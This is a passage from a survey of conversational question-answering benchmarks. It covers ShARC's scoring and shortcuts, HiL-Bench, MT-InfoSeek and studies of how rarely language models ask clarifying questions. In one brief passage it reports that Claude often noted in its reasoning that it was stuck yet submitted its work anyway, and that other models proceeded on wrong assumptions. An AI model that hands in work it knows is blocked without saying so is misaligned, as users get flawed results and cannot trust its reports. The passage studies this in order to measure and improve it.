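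Three people independently annotated a sample of 200 rule texts. All three agreed on whether to answer yes, answer no or ask a question in 72.3% of cases. Saeidi and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 93.9% by comparing one person's choice with the majority vote. This is probably too high, because the majority vote appears to include that person's own choice. The test also left out scenarios and irrelevant questions, so the figure is not a fair target for systems doing the full task.

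### Scoring decisions and questions

ShARC scores a system's choice of response type separately from the wording of its follow-up questions. Micro accuracy is the share of all instances for which the system chose the right type. Macro accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the four types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a system is right on 60% of the instances that call for "yes", "no" or a question, and on 95% of the irrelevant ones. If irrelevant questions make up 5% of the test, its micro accuracy is 61.8% and its macro accuracy is 68.8%. Most published systems have a similar gap between the two scores, probably because a randomly chosen question is easy to recognize as irrelevant.

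For follow-up questions, ShARC uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares the system's wording with a reference question:

BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here pₙ is the share of the system's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and b is a penalty for responses that are too short. BLEU-1 counts single words, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four words.

BLEU-4 can score a wrong follow-up question above a right one. If the reference is "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?" and a system writes "days" instead of "weeks", the question no longer matches the rule but still scores (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4), or 0.66. "Did your job abroad start within the past year?" asks for the right information but scores 0 because it shares only one word with the reference.

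Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Conversational QA*, point out that a rule with several conditions often allows several good questions, but ShARC accepts only one. For instance, one rule text lists goods that sellers can supply to charities free of value-added tax, including talking books, lifeboats and medicine. The reference question is about talking books, the first item, but the system could just as well ask about lifeboats.

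The official program also calculates BLEU only when both the system's output and the reference are questions, so a system that asked only one question in the whole test would score 100 if its wording matched the reference. When Verma and colleagues counted every missed question as a failure, the BiSon system's score fell from 54.1 to 14.3.

### The first results

Saeidi and colleagues tested simple systems on parts of the task before combining them. Without scenarios, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) chose the right type of response 80.8% of the time, and a set of handwritten rules did so 79.1% of the time. The handwritten rules were based on how many words the question shared with the rule text, whether the conditions were joined by "and" or "or", whether the question or rule text contained a negation, and the user's last reply.

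Scenarios were much harder. In this part of the task, a system receives a scenario and a follow-up question and decides whether the answer is yes, no or not settled by the scenario. The highest micro accuracy was 68.2%, but the same system's macro accuracy was 33.3%. A program that always chose "not settled" would get exactly the same scores, since that choice is correct for 4,003 of the 5,866 test cases and for one of the three classes.

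Saeidi and colleagues used this system in their full pipeline, so the pipeline made little or no use of scenarios. It reached 61.9% micro accuracy, compared with 44.8% for a neural network trained on the whole task at once.

The difficulty is unsurprising because the scenarios are so indirect. In a sample of 100 scenarios, 51% required common sense or outside knowledge, as in the example about the baby's father. Others required calculation or comparing dates, and only 25% stated an answer explicitly.

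A user study tested whether a system that asks the right questions would be useful. Five people worked on each of 100 cases, either by reading the rule text or by answering follow-up questions without seeing it. Those who answered questions were right 93% of the time, compared with 68% for those who read the rule. They were also faster, by a factor of more than two according to the main text and slightly less according to the appendix.

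The follow-up questions in this study came from the dataset's annotations, so the result shows what a perfect assistant could achieve. An assistant that asked the wrong questions could mislead users who never see the rule.

### What ShARC tests

ShARC's questions are underspecified because the answer depends on facts about the user, while the question's meaning and the source stay fixed. The dataset does not test conflicting sources. Each instance has one rule text, and before writing a scenario, annotators checked the dialogue parts they received and rejected any that contradicted each other.

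The users are also unusually cooperative. They always answer "yes" or "no" and never change their minds, whereas a real applicant might not know whether their employer counts as being outside the EEA.

Each ShARC instance includes a dialogue history already written by annotators, so a system's bad questions never affect the rest of the conversation. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) turns the test set into a live exchange in which a language model plays the user and answers from information about the user's situation. The system should then end with "yes" or "no", or report that the answer remains open if the simulated user can't supply a necessary fact.

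ShARC also doesn't account for the time users spend answering follow-up questions. Suppose 90% of people who ask about National Insurance have been abroad for less than a year. A system that answered "yes" without asking would be right 90% of the time, and asking would be worthwhile only if the extra accuracy justified the user's time. ShARC counts the immediate "yes" as wrong. This makes sense for decisions about benefits, where a mistake can be expensive, but less so for trivial requests.

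### E3 and the entailment-based systems

*E3* (Zhong and Zettlemoyer, 2019) presents a system that lists the conditions in a rule text and checks which ones the conversation has already covered. In one example, the user asks, "Do I need to pay UK tax on my pension?" The user has already said that they aren't a UK resident. According to the rule text, non-residents usually don't pay, but UK civil service pensions are always taxed in the UK.

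E3 first extracts two spans, "UK resident" and "UK civil service pensions". It then measures how much each span overlaps with the scenario and with each earlier question, using the F1 score that SQuAD uses for answers. "UK resident" scores 0.57 against the earlier question "Are you a UK resident?", while "UK civil service pensions" shares only the word "UK" with it and scores 0.22.

The system combines these scores with BERT's output for the whole input to decide whether to answer or ask. In this example, it asks about the condition not yet covered. An editing component adds words around the extracted span to produce the question "Are you receiving UK civil service pensions?"

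Zhong and Zettlemoyer checked 100 of E3's wrong decisions. In 23%, the system had found a necessary condition but answered without determining whether it was met. In 19%, it asked every necessary question but still reached the wrong conclusion, and in 18% it asked for information it already had. Only 13% came from failing to find a condition, so most of the errors arose after the system had located the relevant text.

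Later systems concentrated on that step. They divide the rule text into clauses with one condition each and predict whether the user's statements entail each condition, contradict it or leave it undecided. *Explicit Alignment and Many-to-many Entailment Based Reasoning for Conversational Machine Reading* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents BiAE, which also learns which statement belongs to which condition, so that irrelevant remarks have less influence. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

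| System | Year | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues' pipeline | 2018 | 61.9% | 68.9% |
| E3 | 2019 | 67.6% | 73.3% |
| DISCERN | 2020 | 73.2% | 78.3% |
| DGM | 2021 | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| BiAE | 2023 | 77.9% | 81.1% |

Progress had nearly stopped by 2021. Cases with scenarios remained harder than those without.

A system can also reach the correct decision without understanding every condition. BiAE judged every condition correctly in only 45% of the development instances it decided correctly, and in 24% of those it got wrong. A program made the labels for this comparison, and some of the misjudged conditions may not have affected the answer.

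### Copying the user's last reply

Verma and colleagues found that in 74.6% of the training instances whose answer is "yes" or "no", the answer is the same as the user's last reply. This is largely because a sensible assistant stops asking questions once the answer is settled. If a rule requires all of several conditions, the assistant stops at the first "no" and answers "no", or answers "yes" after every reply has been "yes". If the rule requires only one of the conditions, the assistant stops at the first "yes" and answers "yes", or answers "no" after every reply has been "no". For such simple rules, the last reply in a finished dialogue always matches the right answer, provided that a "yes" always means a condition is met.

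They identified three other patterns:

- The more questions the history contains, the less likely it is that another one is needed.
- In lists of conditions, 62.8% of the reference questions are about the first condition not yet covered.
- When the scenario and history are both empty, the correct response is "irrelevant" in two thirds of cases.

To show how strong the patterns are, they wrote a short program with three rules. If there is no scenario or history and the question shares few words with the rule text, the program responds "irrelevant". Otherwise, if there are more conditions in the rule than questions asked so far, it puts "Are you" in front of the next condition. In all other cases, it repeats the user's last reply.

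They then tested whether trained systems depended on the order of the replies by shuffling the history in about a fifth of the development instances. If a rule requires two conditions and the replies were "yes" and then "no", the shuffled history ends in "yes", but the correct answer is still no. The table gives micro accuracy.

| System | Original order | Partly shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten program | 63.7% | 58.5% |
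| BERTQA | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| E3 | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| BiSon | 66.0% | 61.5% |

The program came within five points of the best neural system. The overall drops of four to five points also understate the problem, because only a fifth of the instances were shuffled. On those, accuracy must have fallen by about 20 to 25 points.

A system that had learned the rule's logic would not need the replies in any particular order. Shuffling them does create some conversations that would rarely occur, since an assistant would have no reason to continue after a decisive "no". When Verma and colleagues trained BERTQA on data that included shuffled histories and conditions, it scored about the same on all versions of the test (66.0% to 66.5%). Its score on the original version, where the shortcut still worked, fell by two points.

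Verma and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations contain the same patterns, so following the last reply is usually reasonable. It fails on rules that have exceptions or mix "and" with "or", which are also the rules people are most likely to need help with.

### Language models on ShARC

Luo, Tian and colleagues also tested general language models that had no training on ShARC. GPT-3.5 had a micro accuracy of 35.6% on the development set, or 41.1% when the prompt included two examples. Verma and colleagues' handwritten program scored 63.7% on the same set.

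In *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) got much better results by using a language model for only part of the task. Llama 3 70B breaks the rule text into yes/no questions and writes a logical formula that combines them. A smaller model checks whether the scenario answers each question, and a program evaluates the formula.

Each question has the value true, false or maybe, ordered false < maybe < true. "And" takes the lowest value and "or" takes the highest. For National Insurance, the formula is

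outside the EEA AND abroad for 52 weeks or less

With an employer in Canada and an unknown length of stay, the result is min(true, maybe) = maybe, so the system asks a question. If the user then replies "yes", the result is min(true, true) = true. With an employer in France, the result is min(false, maybe) = false, and the system answers without asking. This logic identifies which missing facts could affect the answer. As long as the formula is right, the order of the replies doesn't affect the result.

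When given the questions, Llama 3 70B wrote a formula equivalent to the annotated one for about 92% of 193 hand-annotated rules. When it also had to find the questions, its success rate fell to between 40% and 45%.

The full system had a micro accuracy of 79.0% on the development set and 70.2% on the test set, below BiAE on both. Llama was given only 20 examples, while BiAE was trained on thousands. But the smaller model that processes the scenarios was trained on ShARC data, so the result doesn't show what a general language model can do alone.

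Erwin and colleagues examined 160 of the system's errors by hand and judged 36% of them defensible. In several cases the user asks about selling an item tax-free to a charity, and the system asks whether the buyer is an eligible charity. The reference answer assumes that it is, although nothing in the scenario or history confirms this. If 36% of all errors on the development set were counted as correct, accuracy there would rise from 79.0% to about 87%. Small differences between the best systems may therefore reflect how well they have learned the annotators' assumptions.

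Another limitation is that the reference questions are yes/no questions. In an example from *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions* (2025), the user asks whether "this country" has a social security agreement with the UK, and the rule text lists four countries that do. The language model asks which country the user means. An assistant limited to yes/no questions might have to ask about all four countries one by one, yet BLEU would favor the yes/no wording because it is closer to the reference.

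Researchers still use ShARC. *SemTree* (2026) applies a single readable decision tree to all 8,276 test cases. The tree first checks whether the scenario confirms a required condition, and it checks the question's relevance in only 22.3% of cases.

### HiL-Bench: noticing a gap in the middle of a task

ShARC includes a follow-up question among its four possible outputs, so the system is told that it may ask. A language model working on a longer task has to recognize that information is missing without this cue. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries.

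Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. Of the resulting 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions. The benchmark therefore covers conflicting information, which ShARC leaves out.

Models can send questions to a simulated colleague. Another language model compares each question with a list of the gaps and provides the missing information only if the question is about one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

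The main measure, Ask-F1, is an F1 score in which precision is the share of questions that target a gap and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve.

If a model asks 50 questions and only four are on target, resolving four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so asking about everything scores poorly.

In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

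| Model | Task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
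| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had all the information, so they failed mainly because they didn't obtain what was missing. But the pass rates exaggerate this weakness, because a model must resolve every gap to pass. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all of them in 14% of attempts. Recall and precision are better measures of how well a model asks questions.

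GPT-5.4 seldom asked questions and usually continued with a wrong assumption, while Claude often noticed a problem but did not act on it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Reasoning models often do much the same with incomplete math problems.

Many of the gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude was given only the description of a database task and could not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A test that provides all the relevant text at the start, as ShARC does, does not cover such gaps.

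The scores depend on the list of gaps, so a sensible question about something else counts against a model. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could almost never pass without asking, so the results show what happens when guessing fails but don't measure how often it fails in ordinary work.

Training improved both the questions and the pass rate of a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on new tasks. During training, the model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks and vice versa, so the model had learned something more general than which details database requests tend to omit.

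### MT-InfoSeek: knowing how much is missing

HiL-Bench can't easily show whether a model stopped asking too early because it judged that it had enough information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems with a known point at which the model has enough information. The problems come from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and the guessing game 20 Questions.

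Outside 20 Questions, each problem has a number k, the smallest number of missing facts that is certain to settle the answer. With no scenario, the National Insurance question has k = 2, because a system may need both the employer's location and the length of the stay. If the employer turns out to be in France, the location alone settles the answer. Once the system knows that the employer is in Canada, k falls to 1.

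Huang and colleagues measure whether a model has collected enough facts to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer is right, because a model can guess correctly without asking for the facts it lacks. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters correctly answered 60% to 70% of cases in MediQ, an earlier medical test, from the incomplete information alone.

On the logic problems, the models almost always recognized that something was missing, classifying an average of only 0.6% of the incomplete problems as complete. But when k was 2 or more, they were right about the number of missing facts less than half the time. At k = 2, they guessed too low over four times as often as too high.

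The models were also poor at choosing which facts to ask for. No model picked the right set more than 40% of the time when k was 2, or more than 20% when k was 3. Telling them the value of k helped only a little. They solved the logic problems correctly when given the missing facts, so their difficulty was in asking for them.

A bad first question usually did little harm. For 12 of 14 models, conversations in which only the second question was useful collected enough information almost as often (within five percentage points) as those that started well. Persistence mattered more when more facts were missing. In the medical problems, question order also mattered, because an early finding determines which later findings are relevant. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they collected every necessary fact.

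The problems are artificial, and in most of them a model chooses from a fixed list of facts instead of writing its own question. The models are also told that they may ask, which probably explains why they detected missing information so much more reliably than in HiL-Bench. Most of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer among the strongest, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

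### How often models ask about ordinary requests

Models rarely ask questions in response to real users' requests. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 queries to a commercial AI assistant and judged that over half lacked important information. Seven language models asked a follow-up question about fewer than 11% of these, and larger models did not clearly do better. Some of the queries may not have needed a question, since a user who asks for a laptop recommendation could be happy with a few options at different prices.

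The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on conversations, rewarding each question the model asked for the information it recovered. The model then asked about more than 88% of vague requests without asking needlessly about complete ones. Training can therefore raise the low rate at which current assistants ask questions. Like Trinh and colleagues, the researchers attribute the low rate to training that rewards direct answers.

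Agents that search the web and write reports behave similarly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that most failed to notice when a request lacked key information. Those that did notice usually stated an assumption and continued, which did not reliably improve the answer.

The newest models ask somewhat more often, but their questions are often not about the missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Together, the models asked 609 questions across the benchmark. Only 24% of these were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated.
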